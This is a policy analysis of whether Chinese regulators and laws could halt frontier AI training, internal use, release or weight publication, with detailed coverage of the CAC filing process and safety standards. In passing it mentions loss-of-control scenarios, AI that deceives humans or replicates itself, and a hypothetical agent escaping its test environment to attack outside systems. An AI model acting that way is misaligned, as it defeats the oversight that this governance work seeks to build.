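# Could China's AI Regulators and Safety Bodies Halt Frontier Development?

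## What a pause requires and which Chinese bodies would be involved

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A pause is a temporary halt to developing such models. People who propose one are usually worried about a particular danger, such as a model that helps attackers break into computer networks, or a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. Nearly all the companies that build frontier models, or come close, are American or Chinese, so a lasting pause would probably need both governments.

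China already regulates AI closely. A company must file a public generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launching it. Since February 2025, China has also had the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that presents itself as the Chinese counterpart to the government-backed AI safety institutes in the West. It is less clear whether Beijing could use these arrangements and the state's other powers to stop its frontier developers if a danger appeared, and which bodies would do so.

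### Four things a pause could stop

What a pause requires and which bodies it involves depend on what has to stop. Officials could stop developers from training new models, using finished ones internally, releasing them to the public through an app or a paid interface, or publishing their weights. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run or alter a copy. Chinese developers publish theirs far more often than the leading American companies do.

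In August 2026, Z.ai, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University, delayed releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company judged the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks, while giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. The delay did not require Z.ai to stop training or to stop using the model internally.

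A halt to public release has the same limit, because the company can keep running the model on its own servers, where engineers can use it to write code, generate training data and run experiments for its successor. Capability can therefore keep rising without any new public release. Researchers call the extreme case recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI.

Stopping training alone would leave existing models in use. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A ban in September on all Chinese training runs would not have prevented that. Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by giving it better tools or more time on each task.

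Publishing weights differs from the rest because nobody can undo it. A regulator can take an app offline and later let it back, but it cannot recall a file that people have downloaded. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were out. Safeguards don't solve this, because users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent them, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted in its July assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed.

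Regulators may have little time to intervene. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights on 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government evaluators UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If they had found something alarming, Beijing would have had four days to act before the planned release.

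Some experts close to the Chinese regulator already distinguish between these halts. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, a report from the World Internet Conference, a forum with close ties to the CAC, proposes international emergency protocols that list suspending risky experiments and halting deployment as separate measures.

### Six functions

A pause on any of the four also takes several kinds of work, which different people would do. It might begin with detection, or finding out what a model can do, which needs a good test, access to the model and people who can interpret the result. In the joint test of Kimi K3, for example, the evaluators had the model attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step sequence that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

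Somebody then has to decide that the finding is serious enough to stop work. If governments or companies have agreed a threshold beforehand, crossing it triggers the pause; if not, officials have to debate the decision while development continues. An order then specifies which companies must stop what work, and for how long. To enforce the order, the state needs control over something developers cannot do without, such as a licence, a data centre or access to capital.

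A government that will stop only if its rival stops has to agree with that rival on what counts as an equivalent halt. Someone also has to check that the work has really stopped, because the government that ordered the halt needs to know, and so does its rival if each side's pause depends on the other's.

A state can be very good at some of these functions (detect, decide, order, enforce, match, check) and have almost no capacity for others. China's power to enforce a pause would be of little use if no official learned of the danger in time.

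### The Chinese bodies

A decision to halt a strategic industry would almost certainly go to the Communist Party's top leaders. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 study of who controls what in both countries, traces two lines of authority to them. Cai Qi, the fifth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee and Xi Jinping's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission that oversees the CAC. Ding Xuexiang, who ranks sixth, oversees economic planning and technology as executive vice premier of the State Council, China's cabinet. He also heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, according to *AI Safety in China #19*. Information control and technology development therefore answer to different leaders, and Asia Society thinks Xi divided them deliberately.

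Below them, the CAC is the obvious candidate to order a pause. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which gives some idea of the agency's priorities. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found Chinese authorities still focused on information security and political content rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

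Other ministries have more reach over the data centres where training happens. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards and influences computing infrastructure and hardware. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, coordinates investment and data-centre construction, and has taken part in cases where AI firms tried to restructure overseas. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research. The Ministry of Commerce runs export controls, though in sensitive cases the higher-ranking NDRC can step in.

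The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and threats to the state. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), its minister, Chen Yixin, published an article in September 2026 warning that AI makes it easier to weaponise software flaws. He named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples. The Ministry of Public Security polices companies' network security. The armed forces follow commercial AI through their own channel, and a halt ordered by civilian agencies might not apply to them. The Foreign Ministry would represent China in any talks, but it lacks the rank to direct the others.

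TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under CAC guidance and writes most Chinese AI safety standards. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs its AI safety working group. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* lists vice-chairs from the national computer emergency centre and a public security research institute. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. Version 2.0, from September 2025, suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, but Sheehan and Singer point out that the framework is not binding. Concordia AI, the safety organisation that publishes the newsletter, reported a version 3.0 in September 2026.

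CnAISDA, the other expert body, includes well-connected people such as the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the State Council adviser Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It is a network and does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

Their likely parts in a pause, judging from what each controls today, look roughly like this. A dash means no evident role.

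| Body | Detect | Decide | Order | Enforce | Match | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party leadership, State Council | – | Final say | Through ministries | Through ministries | Final say | – |
| CAC | Pre-launch reviews | Advises | Public services | Public services | – | Public services |
| MIIT | – | Advises | Industry | Computing, hardware | – | Possibly data centres |
| NDRC | – | Advises | Investment | Data centres, capital | – | Possibly data centres |
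| Science ministry | – | – | Funded research | Research money | Attends safety summits | – |
| Commerce ministry | – | – | Exports | Exports | Trade talks | – |
| State Security | Cyber and foreign threats | Advises | – | Security cases | – | Intelligence on rivals |
| TC260 | Risk definitions | – | – | – | – | Standards for tests |
| CnAISDA | Through its members | – | – | – | Expert contacts | – |

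The columns for ordering and enforcing have the most entries, while the detection column has few. The organisations that know most about testing have no power to issue orders. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and concludes that Beijing still lacks an evaluator of frontier risks with clear authority. It finds the same gap in Washington, where CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release.

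The leadership appears to recognize gaps in China's oversight of AI. At the Shanghai conference, Xi called for new AI laws, technical systems to monitor risks and emergency response mechanisms. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can put out. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group observes in the same collection that China so far places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

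### The developers a halt would have to reach

Six companies are mentioned most often in late 2026. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund and shook stock markets in January 2025. Its V4.1 Flash, from September 2026, was for a time the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models. Alibaba makes Qwen, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) makes Doubao, Moonshot makes Kimi, and Z.ai makes GLM. MiniMax, the least prominent of the six abroad, also has its own models.

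*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes dozens of Chinese firms with competitive models, compared with an American frontier contested mainly by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. "Competitive" is a looser standard than "frontier", and a pause aimed at the most capable models might need to cover only the few leading developers. But that group changes, so an order addressed to a fixed list of companies would go out of date quickly. The phone maker Xiaomi, for example, released its first MiMo models in 2025 and within a year accounted for nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic.

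Estimates of how far these companies' models trail the best American ones range from almost nothing to nine months, partly because people measure different things. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023 on a general index of capabilities, and never by less than four. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

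After Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding. But Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one general index in July to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released new models. In the joint British and American test, it reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. It never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 tries, while those models averaged 20.

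GLM-5.3 followed a similar course. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) relayed Z.ai's August claim that the model had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark. Epoch AI's cyber index, published in October, ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model but six to seven months behind the closed models.

Other autumn figures look more extreme. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3 percent. This difference in scores can't be converted into months, because the last few points on a benchmark can take a long time to gain. By contrast, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months because of chip export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training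 a model on another model's outputs.

Independent tests from June to October are probably the best guide to how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model six months older in general ability and one four months older in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the same model four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Together with Epoch AI's October figure, these results suggest a lag of about four to seven months. Much of this evidence concerns cyber skills and open-weight models, so it might not reflect a stronger system that a Chinese company has not released.

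A lag of that size sets a rough limit on what an American pause could achieve alone. If US developers stopped and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese companies would catch up in around half a year and then move ahead. Washington accuses Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation. If they do rely on American models, catching up might take longer because they would have less to learn from. If only China paused, US developers would keep advancing the most capable models, though the pause could cut off the main supply of strong open-weight models.

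American chip controls cannot substitute for a Chinese decision to stop frontier development. In June 2026 Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0, which soon reached OpenRouter's top three. Gul reports that Meituan trained the model entirely on Chinese chips. In a case like this, the United States has no chip supply to cut off, so only the Chinese government could directly stop the training.

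## How a model is cleared for public release, and what the clearance does not cover

A public AI service must complete a filing (*bei'an*) before launch, and CAC officials can test the model behind it during that process. The CAC can therefore hold a product back, but a developer can train a model, use it internally, sell access to it abroad and probably publish its weights without this clearance. The published tests also deal mostly with political and social content.

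### Who has to file

The duty to file comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an English translation. The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, whether through chatbots, apps or an API, the interface that lets other software call a model.

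Article 17 limits the duty to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The April 2023 draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before serving the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The Measures don't define the phrase, and officials read it broadly. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice all public-facing AI services have to file. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous study by Bit Wise, cites industry insiders who said officials sometimes include products meant only for businesses.

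The filing requirement is worded to cover services that might influence the public, however capable their models are. It therefore doesn't apply to a very capable model without an audience.

Companies face three easily confused procedures. The oldest is the algorithm filing, which the CAC introduced in March 2022 for recommendation systems and later extended to synthetic content. A company submits its documents online, and under the 2022 rules it can do so up to ten working days after launch. The second is the filing for generative AI models, which developed alongside the first after 2023. A generative product needs both, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Fangda, call a "dual filing" requirement in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The third is registration (*dengji*), a lighter procedure for an app that calls a model somebody else has already filed.

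| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A public service that recommends or generates content | A chatbot running on the company's own model | An app that calls a filed model through an API |
| Safety paperwork | Self-assessment report | Safety assessment report, blocked keywords, test questions | Similar, but no safety assessment report |
| Review | Mostly a check of documents | Provincial review and testing, then central review | Local CAC office |
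| Estimated time | 2 to 5 months or more | 3 to 6 months | 2 to 3 months |

The time estimates come from a consultancy, Tech Jacks Solutions, and the CAC publishes no data to check them against. The algorithm register is much larger than the list of model filings. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries in the register in November 2025, while the CAC had completed 748 model filings by the end of that year.

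### From application to filing number

An undated guide from Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the steps of a model filing in order. The company first contacts the CAC's provincial office and gets an application form. It then carries out its own safety assessment and writes a report. It submits the report with its user agreement, its privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

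The company also gives officials two types of test account, one with its extra content filters on and one with them off. The unfiltered account shows how the model itself behaves, which would help officials if they ever wanted to measure what it can do.

Provincial officials check the documents and test the model. If they are not satisfied, they tell the company what to fix, and it revises the documents or the model and tries again. They then send the application to the central CAC, whose staff review the documents again and conduct a technical review. A company that fails this stage has to restart the filing. If it passes, it gets a filing number, and the CAC adds the service to a public list that it updates every couple of months. The provider then has to display the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page.

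The real process seems messier than the guide suggests. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through it between April and June 2024. Some sources said that provincial offices test models themselves, while others said that the offices only forward documents to Beijing. Some lawyers had heard that the CAC hires outside agencies to do the testing, but Bit Wise could not find out which agencies. Two years later, Pi and colleagues found that the in-person part of the review, with its repeated consultations and tests, still had no explicit legal basis.

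The rules are weaker once a service has its filing number. A provider must report changes to the information in its filing within ten working days, and must report shutting the service down within twenty. The national safety standard also tells providers to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. Neither rule makes a company wait for approval before it puts an upgraded model into a service that has already been cleared.

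The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), suggests that developers submit few upgrades for review as changes. It lists 133 new filings for September and October 2026 but only one changed filing, while Chinese developers were constantly releasing new versions. This is not proof, because some of the 133 may be new versions of older models. But DeepSeek's record in the algorithm register is similar. By November 2025 the company had only two entries, the first from June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous.

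If established developers upgrade their models under old filings, the CAC could not pause public releases just by refusing to issue new filing numbers. A refusal would stop newcomers first, while the companies with the strongest models kept releasing them.

### What the tests measure

Companies base their safety assessment on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for model filings. TC260 proposed it, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, among others, helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

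The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, promotion of terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to physical or mental health |
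| Failures in sensitive uses | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure |

The developer has to build its own test material around these risks. Its keyword list needs at least 10,000 terms, including 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and the developer should update it weekly. Its main question bank needs at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with monthly updates. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20.

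Two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by blocking every sensitive topic.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
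| Generated content, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |

None of the 31 risks covers a model's ability to attack computer networks, help build a biological weapon, copy itself or deceive its operators. A few come close, since an examiner could file a question about making explosives under terrorism, national security or harm to health. But the test would show whether the model gave an acceptable answer, not how much it knows. The standard also requires developers to look for backdoors in the model and flaws in the software used to build it. These checks protect the model from attackers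 but would not reveal how well it could carry out an attack.

TC260 did mention such dangers in an earlier document from February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (AGORA's translation, 2024). The document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and also named malware and biological and chemical weapons. But that passage was in chapter 4, and the safety assessment had to cover only chapters 5 to 8, so companies could meet the assessment rules without testing for any of these dangers. The 2025 standard omits the passage from its requirements and risk list. TC260 now deals with these dangers mainly in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework.

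The pass marks would also be a poor fit for dangerous capabilities. A regulator may be able to tolerate one bad chatbot answer in ten, but a model that succeeds at hacking once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did, may be good enough for an attacker.

Still, the CAC could build on what it already has, including pre-launch access, unfiltered accounts, a central technical review and a standard that the industry follows. TC260 could add a test for hacking or weapons knowledge to the next version of the standard, and the CAC could then refuse a number to a model that scored too high. It would need evaluators who can run such tests and developers who take the new rules seriously. CSET is unsure how enforceable the stricter parts of even the present standard are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

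### How many services get through

The number of cleared services has roughly quadrupled in less than two years.

| Date | Services filed (total) | Apps registered (total) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| March 2025 | 346 | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

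All these figures originate with the CAC. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 446 new filings during 2025, which gives the total for the end of 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) recorded only 48 more in January and February 2026. The pace then rose to about two a day in September and October, when there were 133 filings.

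Most of these services have nothing to do with frontier AI, but their volume suggests that the CAC can't examine each one in much depth. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the full review for a smaller group of high-risk models. That August the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and make it cheaper for companies. Filings may have sped up since then because the CAC followed through, or because more companies applied.

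Refusals are much harder to count, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models and that about 45 percent had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily been refused. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, for example, and may never have wanted to offer them to the public. One of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and reapply, though some get stuck doing this for a long time. A refusal therefore looks like a delay in practice, and the CAC's lists would not show whether it had ever held back a model because it was dangerous.

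A wait of three to six months would be very long for a frontier developer. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about a month after CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a pace it could not have kept up if every version had gone through the full wait. Large developers may get faster treatment or apply before a model is finished. They may also add new versions to services that have already been cleared, and DeepSeek's two entries are weak evidence of this.

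### Registration or licence

Scholars disagree about whether companies are only registering their models with the CAC or need its permission to launch. The CAC could use the filing process to impose a pause only if its permission is required. Bit Wise quotes two leading specialists who disagree. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many AI firms now merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a licence before launching. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had made the process "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

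The text of the law supports Zhang's view. Article 17 of the Measures refers to filing "formalities", and Article 23 deals separately with cases where another law requires a permit. The 2022 algorithm rules, which Article 17 refers to, allow a company to file after launch.

For the models behind public chatbots, the process looks much more like licensing. Officials test a model in advance, send it back for more training if they dislike its answers, and issue the number only when they are satisfied. Bit Wise concluded that officials can keep a product offline, and Pi and colleagues class the whole system as pre-market approval. The two specialists may partly have been describing different products, because Zhang's account fits quite well with an app that only has to register.

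Some app stores now ask for an algorithm filing number before they list a new app, as Pi and colleagues note. Stores were already removing apps over missing permits before the Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before that date, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* by 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at Han Kun. Those permits came under earlier rules.

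Local governments also reward companies that complete a filing. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a Chinese compliance guide by 崔, 范 and colleagues, lists dozens of such schemes. Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area pays a company 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for a new model filing, and the city's Shijingshan district covers up to 30 percent of a filed model's computing costs, to a maximum of 10 million yuan. These sums suggest that officials see filing as more than a formality. The schemes also give local governments a reason to want applications to succeed, which could create friction if the central government told the provincial offices to slow down.

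Sheehan's reading is therefore the better one for any model that a frontier developer wants to offer to the Chinese public for the first time. The CAC's power is informal, so it could hold back a dangerous model tomorrow without a new law, by not finishing its review. The Guangzhou guide gives no deadline for either stage. But outsiders, including a foreign government that had agreed to stop in return, could not easily tell such a halt from an ordinary backlog.

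Many smaller products also get around the rules. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That is several times the number of services and apps that have been cleared, although some of the 14,000 may have broken rules unrelated to clearance. These products matter less to a pause in frontier development than the few large developers, which are too visible to launch a public service without clearance.

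### What needs no clearance

The drafters of the Measures deliberately left out development. Kobe University scholar 川島 (2025) points out in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* that the April 2023 draft covered the whole chain from development to public service. 汉坤律师事务所's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), which compares the draft and final texts, shows that the agencies struck the words for "research and development" from the opening of Article 2 and added a paragraph exempting companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public.

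In *平衡与发展*, Han Kun lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) read the change as exempting both research and internal use. They thought it would greatly reduce the burden on companies still developing models and reassure those that wanted AI only to make their own staff more productive. The exemption matters for a pause because a developer needs no filing to begin a training run of any size or to let its engineers use the finished model to build the next one.

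Article 17 requires companies to file services, and a model inside the laboratory isn't a service. An official would therefore gain little by arguing that the exemption protects only organisations with no public service, even though that reading would exclude every leading Chinese developer, since they all have one already.

Articles 7 and 8 of the Measures do cover some aspects of training. They require providers of public services to use lawful data, respect copyright and personal information, and give their data labellers clear rules. Article 19 also requires them to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. These provisions could help the CAC learn how a company built a model, but they set no limit on computing power or capability and don't require a company to announce a training run.

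The Measures protect only the public in mainland China, so they also don't cover services for people abroad. Chinese law treats Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as outside the mainland for this purpose. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas first while their filing at home was pending. If services offered from abroad to people in the mainland break Chinese rules, Article 20 lets the CAC have them blocked.

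Open weights are the most serious gap, because a company can't take them back once they are published. The Measures never mention publishing weights, and weights on a download site don't generate text or images until someone runs them. The most natural reading is therefore that a developer can publish weights without filing anything, and that the duty to file falls on whoever uses them to serve the Chinese public. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, from AppInChina, a company that sells app-publishing services, explains that the CAC expects a filing from anyone who fine-tunes a model or hosts it independently. A Shanghai startup that builds a chatbot on downloaded weights would have to file, but a user in Brazil, or a criminal anywhere, would not.

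TC260 once gave developers an indirect reason to file before sharing a model. The February 2024 document required anyone building a service on another company's foundation model to choose one already on file. The requirements of the 2025 standard no longer include that rule. Even when it applied, it could only make an unfiled model less attractive to Chinese businesses.

The standard's rules for AI that runs on a phone show what controlling a local model would involve. Users have to activate the service through an official channel, and the phone needs a security module that screens the model's output, keeps logs and downloads new keyword lists and patches whenever it is online. Open weights come without such a module. The CAC has begun clearing on-phone AI services, including three in September and October 2026.

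### One model from training to release

An invented example shows how late the CAC gets involved. A company in Guangzhou starts training a model called Lingshan in January and finishes in April, when its engineers notice that Lingshan is very good at breaking into computer networks. They use it to work on the code for its successor. In May the company sells access to customers in Singapore, publishes the weights, and applies to file a chatbot for the Chinese market.

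Provincial officials start testing Lingshan in June, send it back in July because it answers too freely about political history, and accept a retrained version in August. The central CAC issues a number in September, the chatbot launches in October, and the company upgrades it in December.

| Stage | Can the CAC say no through the filing system? |
|---|---|
| Training, January to April | No |
| Internal use, from April | No |
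| Service for customers abroad, May | No |
| Publication of the weights, May | Probably not |
| Provincial review, June to August | Yes, by demanding changes or not forwarding the application |
| Central review, September | Yes, by withholding the number |
| Public service, from October | Only afterwards, by ordering corrections or a suspension |
| Upgrade, December | In advance only if the CAC treats it as a new service |

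Officials first examine Lingshan two months after its engineers discovered the danger, and the standard's question banks are not designed to reveal it. A tester using the unfiltered account might still find it by chance. The CAC could then keep the chatbot off the Chinese market and refuse other companies that tried to host the model there. But the engineers would still be using Lingshan to build its successor, and people around the world would already have the weights. The CAC could have acted before the weights were published only if the company had chosen to file before releasing them, which the Measures do not require.

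## Which laws could be used to stop training or internal use

No Chinese law requires a developer to ask permission before it trains a model or lets its own staff use one. Officials who wanted to stop either would have to rely on a law meant for something else. The emergency and national security laws are the broadest of these and could probably justify a halt, although neither lists a dangerous AI model as a reason for one. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that single out frontier models, partly by the scale of their training, but these would apply only when a company transfers the technology abroad.

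| Power | Who may use it | On what finding | Against which activity | Does it reach a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | CAC and other regulators | A breach of the Measures | Public services | Inspectors can ask about training but can't stop it |
| Cybersecurity Law | CAC, MIIT, police | A serious security risk or a failure to protect a network | Running a network | Only if the cluster itself is insecure |
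| Emergency Response Law | Local governments, State Council | A sudden event that may cause serious harm | Equipment, premises, business, power supply | Yes, if officials treat the danger as an emergency |
| National Security and Data Security Laws | Central agencies | A possible effect on national security | Key technologies, data processing | Probably |
| AI ethics review | Mainly the developer's own committee | An ethical risk | Research projects | Probably, but the company reviews itself |
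| Guidelines on AI agents | Nobody can order a halt under them | – | – | No |
| Draft export controls | Commerce and science ministries | The technology is on the list | Transfer abroad | No |

### Suspending a service

The Interim Measures, the 2023 rules behind the filing system, let regulators inspect companies that already serve the public (Article 19) and punish them for breaching the Measures (Article 21). Where a higher law sets a penalty, regulators apply that law. Otherwise they can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The April 2023 draft would also have let them end a service permanently and fine the company up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the agencies dropped both powers from the final text.

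Neither power stops training, since inspectors can only ask questions and a suspension applies only to the service. When a provider finds that its model has produced illegal content, Article 14 of the Measures requires it to fix the problem, and even lists further training as one way to do so.

The CAC might still be able to stop a training run through the implicit threat of a suspension, because a developer with a popular chatbot has a lot to lose. It could ask the developer to stop without stating the consequences of refusing, though the request would have no basis in the Measures.

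### The Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law ranks above the Measures and carries much larger penalties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, amended the law in October 2025, effective January 2026, and added an article on AI. Under Article 20, the state supports AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improves ethics guidelines, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety oversight.

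Article 20 doesn't on its own give any official the power to stop a company. *AI Safety in China #23* points out that it belongs to a chapter on support and promotion and creates no binding duties for developers. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* also says it contains no detailed obligations, but describes it as a legislative basis for later AI rules. The CAC could cite it if it ever wanted to regulate dangerous capabilities and needed a statute to support the rules.

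Other parts of the law require anyone who operates a network to protect it. The amendments raised the top fine for a failure with especially serious consequences to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Regulators can also suspend a company's business, close its websites or apps, or revoke its licence. When provincial or national officials find a serious security risk, they can summon the company's legal representative, and the company must then remove the risk.

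The law's definition of a network is broad enough to include a training cluster, but its duties concern the security of the network itself, such as whether outsiders can break in, steal data or disrupt it. A company could meet every requirement while training a model that was very good at attacking other people's networks. The law also bans supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks, but that ban would not obviously cover a general-purpose model. Officials would have a stronger case if the model had already done harm, for example if an agent under test had escaped and attacked an outside system.

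Officials can also restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public security incident, if the State Council approves. This could cut a data centre off from its users, but training inside it could continue.

### Emergency powers

The Emergency Response Law, which the legislature revised in 2024, lets officials act on equipment directly. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security incidents. After an accident, the responsible government can restrict the use of equipment and premises and halt business activities that might worsen the harm. In a public security incident, it can also take control of equipment and of the electricity supply in a given area. Local governments handle smaller emergencies, and the State Council leads on the most serious ones. An order to switch off a data centre would fit easily within these powers.

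The trigger for these emergency powers is less clear. The law defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes, or may cause, serious harm to society. A training run is slow and planned, and a worrying test result is only evidence that harm is possible. Officials could decide that the result was an emergency, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to stop them, but the law doesn't require that decision. The national emergency plan, which the leadership updated in early 2025, mentions AI security alongside risks such as epidemics and cyberattacks, but sets no threshold for an AI emergency.

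In September 2025, TC260 issued more detailed practice guidelines for companies that provide AI services. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, the guidelines sort incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and grade them on four levels. The second-highest level includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data, and the highest includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Companies can contain an incident by suspending the service or retraining the model, and they are supposed to report significant incidents to regulators. The guidelines mention AI that shares hacking techniques but not loss of control.

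The grading would also understate the danger of an unreleased model. Companies judge severity by the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Even a highly capable model could score low on all three if only the company's engineers can use it, because it may not have affected any outside service or harmed anyone yet.

### Security reviews

Officials could also open a security review, which doesn't require an emergency. Article 59 of the National Security Law of 2015 provides for reviews of key technologies and of other activities that might affect national security. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds reviews of data processing and makes their results final. Training a model is a form of data processing, so a review could cover it.

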